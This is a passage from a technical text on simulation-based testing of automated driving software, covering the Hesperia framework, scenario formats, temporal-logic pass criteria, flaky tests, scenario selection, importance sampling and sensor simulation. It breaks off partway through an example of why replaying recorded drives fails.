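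Hesperia also controls the system's clock. Every component has to get the time from the framework, not from the computer it runs on, so the same components can run unmodified in tests that go faster or slower than real time. If a module read the computer's clock in a simulation running at ten times normal speed, it would measure a tenth of a second while the simulated car drove for a full second, and would calculate a speed ten times too high. But a controlled clock hides slow code, as in the earlier example of the pedestrian.

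Hesperia uses a graphics card to imitate a laser scanner, which measures distances along a line. It builds a 3D scene from the scenario and places a virtual camera where the scanner would sit on the car. It then projects the scan line into the scene, as a slide projector would. A small program on the graphics card calculates the distance from the camera to each point on the line and stores it in the image. Hesperia reads these distances, converts them into the scanner's coordinates, and sends them in the data format of a real scanner, the Sick LMS 291. It can also pass the rendered picture to the software as a camera image.

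The validators come last. In the summer of 2009, a project at Berkeley used Hesperia to develop navigation software that had to find a route on a digital map and drive it. Berger and Rumpe describe three validators:

- DestinationReachedReporter passes if the vehicle finally reaches its destination.
- ShortestRouteChosenReporter calculates the shortest route between two points from the scenario's map, and passes if the vehicle has driven through every waypoint on it.
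- DistanceToRouteReporter passes if the vehicle never strays from a given route by more than a set distance.

None of the three is enough alone, because a car can reach its destination by cutting across a lawn, or stay close to its route by never moving. The developers therefore combined them in test cases. In Hesperia, every component broadcasts its messages, so a validator can receive them without any change to the tested software. Caroline's system would have required changes, because each module sent its data to particular recipients. A server ran the tests automatically. Two of the tests alone produced 12 megabytes of results each time, so the developers also needed a program to condense the results into a readable report.

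Hesperia could not show whether perception would work on a real street, because Berger and Rumpe did not compare its data with recordings from a real scanner. They measured how fast it produced data, and a fast simulation can still be wrong. With a model of central Braunschweig made of about 44,000 triangles, Hesperia simulated three scanners at 166 frames per second, more than twice the rate of the real device. When they added detailed ground heights, which brought the model to 1.2 million triangles, the rate fell to 16 frames per second, less than a quarter of the real device's rate. A slow simulation can still be useful for overnight tests.

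The method calculates where a beam meets a surface, but a real beam may also pass through a window, return too weakly from a wet black car, or bounce off a raindrop. The simulated camera and scanners share one scene, so their readings are consistent, while real sensors often give conflicting readings and the software has to select which to use. Passing such a test shows that the perception code can process well-formed data and that the rest of the chain responds properly, but not how well the code recognises a real pedestrian. Making simulated sensors more realistic has become a separate field of research.

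### Scenario formats in use today

Hesperia's developers created their own scenario language, so a scenario written in it was of little use to anyone with another simulator. Berger's later work on automated simulation includes *Simulations on Consumer Tests* (Berger, Block and colleagues, 2015), which deals with emergency braking. New projects now usually use a family of free formats from ASAM, an industry association that publishes standards for vehicle development and testing.

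OpenDRIVE describes the road network: the shape and height of roads, their lanes and markings, signals, and how roads and lanes connect at junctions. It does not cover moving objects, or trees and buildings, which need a separate 3D format. ASAM (2026) released version 1.9.0 in May.

OpenSCENARIO describes what happens on those roads, and exists as two separate standards. OpenSCENARIO XML, which ASAM (2026) updated to version 1.4.0 in May, works like a storyboard. An act begins when a condition is met, such as a car coming within 30 metres of the vehicle ahead, and sets off actions such as a lane change. It suits a test that must run exactly the same way each time. The criteria for passing the test normally belong in a separate test specification.

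OpenSCENARIO DSL, which ASAM (2026) updated to version 2.2.0 in March, is a programming language for scenarios. A tester can describe what should happen, such as a vehicle cutting in ahead, and let a tool choose the road, speeds and distances. This makes it easy to produce many variations, but someone still has to decide which are worth running. The same file can also include checks and measurements.

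*Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA* (Gamage and Gamage, 2026) puts a typical scenario at 150 to 300 lines in XML and 20 to 50 in the domain-specific language (DSL). In its example, a lorry starts 5 metres behind a car in the lane to its right, overtakes, cuts in and brakes hard. The file sets the lorry's overtaking speed as the car's speed plus 12.42 mph (20 km/h). If a tester raises the car's speed from 35 to 50 km/h, the lorry's rises from 55 to 70 km/h, and the overtaking still works.

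The DSL's weak point is its tools. Gamage and Gamage wrote their own compiler because the existing software for CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, only partly supported the language. Their compiler handles version 2.1, one behind the current version. A team that exchanges scenarios with a supplier should therefore agree on the version and on which features both simulators support. Even so, ASAM warns that the same scenario will not necessarily give the same result on different simulators.

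Language models can also write scenario files from a plain description or a crash report. Gamage and Gamage list several tools that do this. These tools save a lot of typing, but a file can compile and run without errors and still test the wrong thing. If the requirement describes a car cutting in from the right and the file has one cutting in from the left, only comparing the file with the requirement will reveal the mistake.

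### One requirement as a formula

Suppose the requirement is that the car must stop at least 2 metres short of a stationary obstacle in its lane. In the test, the car drives at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) on a straight, dry road. The system starts braking 0.5 seconds after it detects the obstacle and slows the car at 6 m/s². The car travels 6.9 metres before braking starts and another 16.1 metres while braking (v²/2a), so it needs 23.0 metres to stop, or 25.0 metres with the required gap.

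Temporal logic is a good way to write the pass condition. It adds terms for time, such as "always" and "eventually", to ordinary logic. Jansen (2019), in *Automated Testing of Models of Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a test language on such formulas, from which a tool works out whether a simulated run is true or false. A variant called signal temporal logic adds time limits in seconds and works with measured quantities such as distance. In this notation, the condition is

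G[0,10] (d ≥ 2),

where G stands for "globally", meaning always, and d is the distance in metres from the front bumper to the obstacle. The formula is true if d is at least 2 at every moment in the first ten seconds after detection.

A validator can also calculate the margin of satisfaction, which is the amount by which the run passed or failed. For this formula, the margin is the smallest value of d − 2 during the ten seconds, positive if the run passes and negative if it fails.

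| Obstacle detected at | Braking | Distance needed to stop | Smallest gap | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 6 m/s² (dry) | 23.0 m | 7.0 m | +5.0 m | Pass |
| 24 m | 6 m/s² (dry) | 23.0 m | 1.0 m | −1.0 m | Fail, without a collision |
| 30 m | 4 m/s² (wet) | 31.1 m | 0 m | −2.0 m | Fail, with a collision at about 10 km/h |

People are likely to argue about the second run, because the car hits nothing. It fails because the team agreed on 2 metres beforehand, perhaps to allow for errors in measuring distance. In the third run, detecting the obstacle at 30 metres, which was ample on a dry road, is too late on a wet one. To pass, the system would have to detect it at least 33.1 metres away.

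The margin is most useful when every test passes. If an update reduces it from 5.0 metres to 0.4 metres, a pass/fail result won't show the change. A search program can also use the margin to look for scenarios in which the system comes closest to failing.

But a margin measures only what is in the formula. Once the car touches the obstacle, the gap is zero and the margin is −2.0, whether the impact was at 10 km/h or 50 km/h. To measure how severe a collision was, the team also has to record the impact speed. The margin of "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins, so a formula that combines a gap in metres with a speed in metres per second compares numbers in different units. The team should scale the two margins first or report them separately.

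### When nobody knows the correct answer

The car's correct behavior was easy to specify for the stopping test, but nobody can write down the correct steering angle for each of a million camera images. It is also hard to check that a route through a large city is the shortest one. ShortestRouteChosenReporter had to calculate the shortest route itself, and if its method contained the same mistake as the navigation software, both would produce the same wrong route.

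A metamorphic test can reveal errors even when the tester doesn't know the right answer. It runs the system twice, with a deliberate change in between, and checks how the two results relate. Suppose the navigation software finds a route of 4.2 kilometres, then one of 4.0 kilometres after the tester closes a street on the map. Closing a street can't make the shortest route shorter, so at least one result is wrong. Likewise, adding a street must never make the route longer, and rotating the whole map by 90 degrees must not change the route's length.

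The same idea works for driving. A distant parked car behind a barrier, or a slightly brighter sky, should not change how the tested car brakes.

A plausible relation can be wrong. In the stopping example, detecting the obstacle 5 metres earlier leaves a final gap 5 metres larger, because the car always brakes at 6 m/s². A better car might use the extra distance to brake more gently and stop 3 metres from the obstacle instead of 7. A test that required a larger gap would wrongly fail that car. A safer relation requires only that earlier detection never turns a pass into a failure. Mirroring a scene can also produce an invalid test, because software written for traffic on the right cannot be expected to drive normally on a road where everybody keeps left.

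Metamorphic tests also can't detect an error that affects both runs equally. Software that misses a pedestrian both in sunshine and in light rain passes because its results are consistent. These tests therefore work better as an addition to tests with a known answer than as a replacement for them.

### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

The formula G[0,10] (d ≥ 2) has a serious gap because it doesn't require the car to move. A car that stands still 30 metres from the obstacle for ten seconds passes with a margin of +28 metres, while the car that drove up at 50 km/h and stopped properly had a margin of only +5.0 metres. Developers or an automatic tuning program trying to increase the margin would therefore get a better result by keeping the car still.

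The remedy is to test for progress as well. The validator can discard any run in which the car was not travelling at 50 km/h when the obstacle came into view. A second test, on the same road without the obstacle, can require the car to keep its speed, which also catches needless braking. At a junction, a right-of-way check also needs a maximum waiting time, as Caroline's trouble with the judges shows. The limit should apply only when there is a large enough gap in the traffic, because a car is right to wait for a stream of vehicles.

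A requirement that begins with "if" can also pass when it shouldn't. For example, the rule "if the system detects an obstacle, the car must stop within ten seconds" is logically true whenever the first part is false. A system that never detects the obstacle therefore passes, even if the car hits it. The validator should use the obstacle's true position from the simulator, not the position that the tested system reports. It should also count how often the "if" part came true, because a run in which the obstacle never appeared doesn't test whether the car stops.

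Vague pass conditions are harder to spot, because everyone reads them in their own way. "Detection at 26 metres" may mean the distance from the front bumper or from a camera 2 metres behind it. The car in the example stops 3.0 metres from the obstacle and passes under the first reading, but stops 1.0 metre away and fails under the second. "No collision" also needs a duration. On the wet road, the car hits the obstacle about 3.2 seconds after detecting it, so a simulation that ends after 3 seconds records no collision.

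A story card can use words such as "safely", "promptly" and "smoothly", but the validator needs a quantity, a limit, a place to measure from and a period of time. The people who wrote the requirement should confirm them. Otherwise the programmer who writes the validator sets the acceptance criterion, often without noticing. A simple way to test a validator is to check that it accepts a run with a good stop and rejects runs in which the car collides, never moves or stops 1.9 metres from the obstacle.

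### Identical runs with different results

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. Flaky tests are common in driving simulation. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios run in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky. The causes included bugs in the simulator and the way it renders images.

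*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists further causes for a small mobile robot in a simulator: variations in the physics calculations, rounding, the order in which the computer handles events, the time a neural network needs, and delays in messages between programs. Most of these differences are tiny, but a tiny difference can change the result when the car is near the limit. If the car in the stopping example detects the obstacle at 25.1 metres, it passes with 8 centimetres to spare. If a message then arrives 10 milliseconds late, the car travels another 14 centimetres before it stops, and the test fails.

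Changing simulators can make a larger difference. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows the same lane-keeping system following quite different paths in different simulators. A result that appears in only one simulator may come from a fault in the car's software or in the simulator, and the result alone isn't enough to tell which.

Flaky tests are a problem because a single failure can block a release. As *SensoDat* (2024) points out, such a failure does not necessarily reveal a bug in the system. Developers who have chased several false alarms start to ignore real failures. Repeating a failed test and accepting the first pass is dangerous, because a car that fails half of all runs has an 87.5% chance of passing at least one of three. Even without repeats, a single pass is weak evidence when the fault is rarer. A car that fails one run in ten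 passes a single run 90% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The fix depends on the source of the variation. To find it, a team can record the steering and braking commands from one run and replay them several times without the driving software. If the car's path still varies, the simulator is at least part of the cause. The team can then use the same random numbers and time-step length in every run, run the programs one at a time in a set order, and keep every tool at the same version.

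If the playback is identical each time, the variation probably comes from the driving software or its timing, and may well occur in customers' cars too. Forcing the software to behave identically in the test would then hide that variation. It is better to run the test many times, set a maximum failure rate in advance, and report the spread of the margins along with the number of passes. Ten passes with margins between 4.8 and 5.1 metres are much more reassuring than ten with margins between 0.1 and 9 metres.

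## Choosing which scenarios to run

A single scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, has endless variants. The car can approach at 31 km/h or 49 km/h, the pedestrian can walk or run, and the road can be dry, damp or covered in leaves. A test suite is finite, so a team needs a method for choosing scenarios and needs to know what it can conclude about the ones it left out.

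### From a sentence to a test case

Engineers usually describe scenarios at three levels of detail. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed these levels in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* because hazard experts work with scenarios written as sentences, which have to be turned into numerical values before a simulator can run them.

| Level | Form | The pedestrian example |
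|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on a city street |
| Logical | A range for each parameter, sometimes with probabilities | Car at 30–50 km/h; pedestrian appears 10–50 m ahead, walking at 3–10 km/h |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Car at 50 km/h; pedestrian appears 20 m ahead, walking at 5 km/h |

The parameter ranges need rules that connect them, because otherwise a generator fills the test suite with scenes that no real road contains. In Menzel and colleagues' example, a car follows a truck round a motorway bend, so the truck must always be ahead of the car. Some parameters also vary together, such as lane width and the radius of a bend.

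*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a concrete scenario with pass/fail criteria. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of "concrete". Some people call a scenario concrete when only attributes such as the starting speed are fixed, while others require every road user's whole path to be fixed. Two teams should agree on which meaning they are using before they compare results.

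Mistakes also arise when verbal descriptions are turned into numerical ranges. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) calls a mismatch between the verbal and the numerical operational design domain (ODD) a major source of gaps in specifications. If the ODD includes "rain" but the logical scenario stops at 10 millimetres an hour, the tests omit heavier rain that the car is allowed to drive in.

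### Where scenarios come from

Regulations are the easiest source of scenarios because they already list situations the system must handle. These lists rarely include realistic parameter values, so *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) takes the situations from UN Regulation No. 157 and looks for real examples of them in motorway recordings.

Experts can add situations that no regulation mentions. They need a checklist to do this, and even with one they list only what they can imagine. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes a checklist with five layers: the road and its surface, signs and traffic lights, temporary changes such as roadworks, road users and their movements, and weather and light.

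Crash records contain situations that people did not imagine, and *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats these records as a primary source of ground truth. But they show how human drivers crash, and automated systems fail differently. Software doesn't fall asleep, but it can mistake a barrier for a parked car, as the autonomous vehicle Caroline did in 2007.

Driving logs record ordinary traffic in detail. An engineer can extract a concrete scenario from a recorded drive and assign it to a logical scenario, as *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) explains. A recording that fits none of the existing logical scenarios is especially useful because it reveals a gap in the list. But near-misses make up only a tiny fraction of any log.

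### Ten parameters with five values each

If a logical scenario has ten parameters and the team tries five values of each, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. At one minute per detailed simulation, a thousand computers would need about a week to run them all. Two hundred such scenarios would take nearly four years, and the software would change long before then.

Pairwise testing greatly reduces the number of runs by requiring only that every value of each parameter appear at least once with every value of every other parameter. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 combinations to cover. Each run covers 45 of them, so covering them all takes at least 25 runs. Because some combinations repeat across runs, a real list, called a covering array, has a few dozen runs.

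The argument for testing small combinations of inputs comes from ordinary software. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs exposed more than 90% of failures. *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) reports a finding by NIST, the US standards agency, that combinations of four to six inputs are enough to trigger all failures.

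A list of runs that covers only pairs of values would probably miss the earlier case of low sun, a wet road and an umbrella, in which each condition was harmless without the others. Any three parameters have 125 combinations of values, so a list of 45 runs covers at most 36% of them. Covering every triple takes at least 125 runs, and covering every group of six takes at least 15,625, still far fewer than the 9.8 million needed to cover every full combination.

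A covering array can also miss a fault that lies between the chosen values. If the team tests with the pedestrian at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres, it won't discover that the car loses track of people between 33 and 37 metres, where it switches from one sensor to another. Distances and speeds are continuous, so "100% pairwise coverage" means only that the tests include every pair of the values the team chose.

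Teams need to check coverage of road layouts separately. The CARLA simulator's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts, so a team that picks routes at random will rarely test one. *ComOpT* (2021) avoids this by systematically combining categories such as weather, manoeuvre and junction type. Each new scenario covers as many untested combinations as possible, and teams can exclude combinations they don't want.

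A finite test suite can prove that some software is correct. In *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) discuss a train controller that can only brake, coast or accelerate. Testers can group its inputs into classes that the controller treats alike and build a suite that every faulty version fails. The proof depends on assumptions, such as a maximum number of internal states, which engineers can check in the source code. Eder and colleagues propose this method for individual modules and rely on simulated and real system tests for the rest. The method is impractical for software that takes camera images as input, because nobody can divide all possible images into a manageable number of such classes.

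### Searching for failures

A search uses the result of each run to choose the next one. It needs a score, such as the margin of satisfaction from the stopping test or the shortest time to collision. A genetic algorithm, one of the most common methods, might work like this:

1. Run 50 random versions of a logical scenario and record the margin of each.
2. Keep the ten with the smallest margins.
3. Make new versions that take some values from one survivor and some from another, and alter a few values slightly.
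4. Run the new versions and repeat until the car fails or the computing budget runs out.

The method works if combining two nearly dangerous scenarios often produces a more dangerous one. This is plausible when one has a short gap and the other a high closing speed, but it isn't guaranteed. Adding cars, for instance, can slow the traffic and make a scene safer. A search that finds no failures may therefore have explored the wrong scenarios.

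Covering arrays and searches work well together. *A Tutorial on Sim-ATAV* (Tuncali, 2019) describes a framework in which a search can start from the runs in a covering array. The array covers every pair of, say, car model and pedestrian clothing, and the search then adjusts the distances and speeds.

Zhong and colleagues reviewed 32 works on testing in detailed simulators. Some searches were designed to stop at the first failure, and others to find the most severe failure or many different ones. Variety matters because a search tends to return to a weakness it has already found. With a tool called DoppelTest, 52 of 330 scenarios ended in accidents, but only four of the 52 were distinct. The rest differed in details that should not have affected the tested car.

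Another approach is to train the other road users to cause crashes. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) describes a neural network that controlled the eight cars nearest to the tested one and was rewarded for each crash. Ordinary training stalled because almost every moment of driving is harmless and gives the network nothing to learn from. After the researchers discarded the harmless moments, which made up 99.3% of the steps, the network learned to cause crashes.

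An adversary rewarded for any crash may ram the tested car. To prevent this, the designer has to limit how the other cars can move and check that a reasonable driver could have avoided the crash.

### Scenarios drafted by language models

Early attempts to have language models write scenarios often produced files with syntax errors or contradictory events. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) therefore builds on a formal scenario language instead of free text.

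In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to draft a specification in temporal logic. A checking program returns any errors for repair. An optimiser then alters realistic traffic as little as possible until it satisfies the specification.

To create a scenario such as a dangerous cut-in that the tested car can still escape, Zeng and colleagues optimise the two cars' paths one after the other. They first find a path for the attacking car against a car that does not react, then fix that path and work out a response for the tested car that begins only once the attack is visible. If the optimiser adjusts both cars together, it may make the tested car safe by moving the attacker away, which cancels the attack.

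In a test on 400 cases of cut-ins and braking lead vehicles, the method produced valid scenarios 71% of the time, as judged by separate programs. A scenario was valid if the threat was real and the tested car could avoid a collision. A hand-written method with settings tuned for each scenario type reached 57%. When a language model wrote the optimisation code directly, with no repair step, fewer than a tenth of the scenarios were valid. Turning manoeuvres remain a weakness, with valid scenarios in 13% of attempts on one dataset and at most 2% on another.

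In all 284 valid scenarios, the car could escape by braking in its lane at no more than 2 m/s². None of the tests is therefore impossible, but they are fairly gentle, since a car on dry asphalt can brake at 8 m/s². A team that wants harder cases has to change the constant that sets the severity of the threat.

Other recent tools are designed to make the attackers more realistic. *AnchorDrive* (2026) uses a language model to simulate the dangerous encounter and a generative model to regenerate the traffic around it. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) retrieves records of real crashes in similar scenes and uses them to guide the simulated drivers.

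### Measuring a one-in-a-million failure

A search can show that a failure is possible. To find out how often it would happen in traffic, the team has to draw scenarios with the frequencies of real traffic and count failures. If n runs produce f failures, the estimated probability is f/n, and its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the true probability. Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for a small p is almost exactly 1/√(np). For a relative error of 10%, np has to be 100, so the team needs enough runs to expect about 100 failures. If p is 10⁻⁶, that means 10⁸ runs. At one minute each, a thousand computers would need about ten weeks for a single version of the software.

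Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous situations more common in the test and correcting for it afterwards. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic, q(x) its probability in the test, and I(x) equal 1 if the car fails and 0 if it doesn't. Then

p = Σ P(x) I(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × I(x).

The second sum is an average over scenarios drawn with the test's probabilities, in which each failure counts with the weight w(x) = P(x)/q(x). The estimate from n runs is therefore

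(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ).

It is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as the test can produce every scenario in which the car might fail.

Suppose a very close cut-in happens in one in 10,000 runs, and the car fails in one in 100 of those. The failure probability per run is 10⁻⁶. If the team puts a close cut-in into every second run, the car fails about once in 200 runs, and each failure gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. After 20,000 runs the team expects 100 failures, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0002/20,000 = 10⁻⁶. The relative error is 10%, as before, with 5,000 times fewer runs.

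The method is risky when the team is wrong about which scenarios are dangerous, because almost any single estimate will then be far off, even though the estimates are correct on average. Suppose the car also fails once in 100,000 ordinary runs, for a reason unrelated to cut-ins. The true failure probability is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Only 10,000 of the 20,000 runs are ordinary, so there is a 90% chance that none of them shows this fault. The team would then report 10⁻⁶ with an error of 10%, when the true rate is eleven times higher. In the other 10% of cases, a single ordinary failure, with a weight of about 2, would push the estimate to around 10⁻⁴.

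Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole drives among many cars. The other cars mostly behave as in recorded traffic, but a neural network learns when one of them should make a dangerous move, and with what probability. Its training penalises crashes with large importance weights, because such weights make the estimate erratic.

In a simulated 400-metre drive on a two-lane motorway, the method needed 91,000 runs on average to reach a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%. Natural traffic would need 190 million runs for the same precision by the formula's estimate, about 2,100 times as many. The method needed about 2,400 times fewer runs at a simulated roundabout, and between 1,000 and 100,000 times fewer across all the experiments. The researchers also tested a real car running the open-source Autoware software on two test tracks, where it reacted to simulated traffic.

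These savings are relative to simulation with natural traffic. Any error in the traffic model carries over to the estimates. If close cut-ins are twice as common on the road as in the recordings, the estimated rate of failures they cause will be half the true rate, however many runs the team adds. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) estimates that the chance of a crash at any given moment of driving is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, which is why even very large sets of recordings give little information about how crashes begin.

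### Finding faults and estimating risk

Searches and risk estimates can both produce a collision count, and people often confuse the two. In the motorway experiment by Feng and colleagues, the car crashed in 0.32% of the accelerated runs and 0.000016% of the natural ones. Quoting the first number as a crash rate would overstate the risk by a factor of 20,000. The weights correct for this, but most searches can't supply them. A genetic algorithm, for example, has no fixed probability of choosing a given scenario.

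Comparing two versions of the software by their search results is also misleading. Suppose a search finds 300 collisions in the old version and 100 in the new one. If the old version fails only when a lorry reverses out of a farm gate at night, and the new one fails in an ordinary cut-in, the new version may be far more dangerous.

A suite designed to estimate risk is poor at finding faults. A failure that occurs in one of every million runs of natural traffic has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 runs, so developers learn almost nothing from a clean result about what to repair.

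*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group as the Nature study, proposes independent testing based on this separation. A "Behavioral Competency Test", modelled on a driving test, checks known situations at several levels of risk, and each run is pass or fail. A "Driving Intelligence Test" then uses importance sampling to estimate the crash rate in simulated traffic.

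The second test can also show when the tested car puts itself in a dangerous position. A scenario that begins with a cut-in cannot show whether the tested car would have spent the previous minute in the other driver's blind spot. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A suite of only extreme cases would miss most such situations.

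### The case against current test methods

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that many published methods do not support objective conclusions about safety. One of their complaints is false rejection, in which a car fails a test that it could not have passed. They collected figures from studies that had examined who caused the simulated accidents:

| Test method | Accidents examined | Not attributable to the tested car |
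|---|---|---|
| Other cars placed at random, driving at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 |
| CARLA Leaderboard | 104 | 25 |

Poorly chosen scenarios can also cause false acceptance, where an unsafe car passes because few of the tests put it in danger. Suppose two cars approach a merge at the same speed, and they collide only if their distances from it differ by 10 metres or less. If the tested car starts 50 metres away and the other car's starting distances are spread evenly between 0 and 100 metres, the tested car passes 80% of the tests even if it ignores all traffic.

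Li and colleagues propose calculating which tests are informative. Take a car 10 metres before a merge, moving at 5 m/s and able to accelerate at 2 m/s². It reaches the merge in 1.53 seconds. A car with priority, approaching at 50 km/h, covers 21.3 metres in that time. If it is closer than that, the tested car has to wait. If it is more than 27.8 metres away, the tested car can merge without changing speed, and the test shows nothing. Between those distances, the car can go first only by speeding up. (The example ignores the lengths of the cars.)

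Li and colleagues' deeper objection is that testers who concentrate on the hardest cases assume a car that passes a hard test will pass an easier one. They call a system with this property "rational". They tested eight open driving systems in simulation, four built from separate modules and four based on end-to-end neural networks. Five of the eight, including all four end-to-end systems, passed a hard case but failed an easier one, in up to 7.3% of the tests of a given type. One system, LMDrive, merged ahead of a car 35 metres away but waited when a second car followed 10 metres behind the first, although the second car should have made no difference.

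Testers also assume that a successful manoeuvre shows the car is safe at every point along the way. The driving system in CARLA, starting 11 metres from a junction at 5 m/s, crossed safely ahead of another car. When the researchers started it 2.7 metres further on, with the speeds and positions from that point in the first run, it accelerated less and collided. None of the eight systems accelerated consistently, and only one braked consistently. Li and colleagues conclude that strong safety guarantees are unattainable unless developers design their systems to be testable.

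The counts of false rejections overstate the problem because they are based on blame, which is the wrong criterion. A careful driver who sees another car running a stop sign in time will brake anyway, and the standard in Regulation 157 is whether such a driver could have prevented the collision. Zhong and colleagues also want automated cars to escape avoidable accidents that others cause. Some of the 151 accidents from AV-Fuzzer may therefore be real failures. Running a reference driver model through the same scenarios would show which ones, and Zeng and colleagues serve a similar purpose by checking that an escape exists.

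The finding about easier cases is harder to address. Importance sampling gave a rate eleven times too low when a car failed unexpectedly in an easy situation, even though a statistical estimate in principle doesn't need a rational system, since it counts whatever failures occur. A team can reduce the danger by running a sample of easier variants around every hard test the car passes, and by reserving a good share of its runs for ordinary traffic.

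A developer could also object that some of the results rest on only two or four starting positions, and that these eight systems are not the ones in commercial robotaxis. The, second objection is only partly right, because *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes two of the eight, Apollo and Autoware, as widely used commercially. Developers of other systems could show whether the results apply to theirs by publishing the same tests.

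The restart experiments have another possible explanation. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started at 27.5 m/s than when it slowed through that speed from 30 m/s. At 27.5 m/s, a car covers that distance in just under a second. The car slowing from 30 m/s would already have confirmed the obstacle and built up brake pressure, while the restarted car would have done neither, even though its speed and position were the same. Testers can check this by letting the software run for a few seconds before the obstacle appears, and by saving and restoring its full internal state when they restart a manoeuvre halfway.

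## Simulating sensors and traffic, and checking the simulator

A search can run thousands of versions of the pedestrian and the parked van overnight. The results apply to a real street only if the simulated sensors and people behave roughly like real ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real runs, known as the reality gap. It examines the gap in six parts of a test: the scenario, the other road users, perception, localization (how the car works out its own position), actuation, and the computer that runs the software. Each part can be real or simulated, so a test report should list which parts were real and which were simulated. For example, "hardware-in-the-loop" could mean a real computer with either simulated cameras or recorded images.

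### What the driving software receives

| Input | Good for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Object list: positions and speeds that go straight to the decision software | Large numbers of quick tests of braking, gaps and right of way | Everything that perception gets wrong |
| Rendered data: images, lidar points and radar echoes calculated from a 3D model | The whole chain, in situations that nobody has recorded | Any effect missing from the sensor model |
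| Recorded drives | Perception on real data; comparing two versions of the software | The consequences of the new software's actions |
| Scenes that neural networks rebuild or generate | Realistic images from new positions; rare weather and events | Surfaces that no camera recorded; often, reliable true positions |

Object lists take little computation to simulate because they skip perception. In *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), simple simulators that supplied true positions or simplified the car's motion ran 1.8 to 4 times faster than detailed ones.

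A tester can add perception faults to a simulation by deleting or shifting objects, as Caroline's developers did, but the pattern of the errors matters as much as their number. Suppose the real camera software misses a pedestrian in 10% of images, at 30 images a second. If the simulator deletes the pedestrian from each image independently with a 10% chance, the probability of missing 15 images in a row, a gap of half a second, is 10⁻¹⁵. Real misses come in runs, because low sun that hides the pedestrian in one image will usually hide them in the next ten. Random deletion therefore almost never produces the long gaps that are most likely to cause a collision.

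With rendered sensor data, the test includes the perception software again. For a camera, the simulator draws the scene and then has to imitate the lens, the exposure and the noise of the image chip. For lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, it follows each pulse to a surface and calculates how much light returns. If the surface is wider than the beam and the air is clear, that amount is proportional to the surface's reflectivity divided by the square of the distance. Suppose a lidar can just detect a white van, which reflects 80% of the light, at 200 metres. A black coat reflects 5%, a sixteenth as much, so the lidar detects it only up to a quarter of the distance, or 50 metres. A simulator that calculates only where the beam lands, as Hesperia did, would show the lidar detecting the coat at 200 metres too.

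Radar is even harder to simulate because its waves bounce off guard rails and the road. A real radar sometimes detects a "ghost" car on the far side of a rail. A simulator that models only the direct path doesn't produce these ghosts, so the team can't use it to test whether the car would brake for one.

Accurate sensor models are hard to buy. *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions* (Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad, 2025) reports the experience of participants in a nine-partner project that compared track tests of a Volvo XC90 with simulations. They said that only a sensor's supplier could model it correctly, but that suppliers don't disclose the sensor's limitations and no one else can inspect the model. A buyer can still test the real sensor on a few known targets, in rain and facing the sun, and compare its output with the model's.

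### Why replay breaks down

Recorded drives contain real sensor data with all its flaws, but they don't show how other traffic would respond if the new software drove differently from the recorded car. Suppose the recorded car passes a cyclist at a steady 50 km/h, followed by another car 15 metres behind. The new software instead brakes at 3 m/s² to stay behind the cyclist.

1. After one second, the tested car should be 1.5 metres behind its recorded position. The recorded images are still close to what its camera would deliver.
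2. After two seconds, the difference is 6 metres. The images come from a car that never braked, so the cyclist keeps getting closer at the original rate.
3. The software reacts by braking harder, because its first attempt has had no visible effect.
4. After three seconds, the difference is at least 13.5 metres, and the images no longer match any drive that the tested car could have made.

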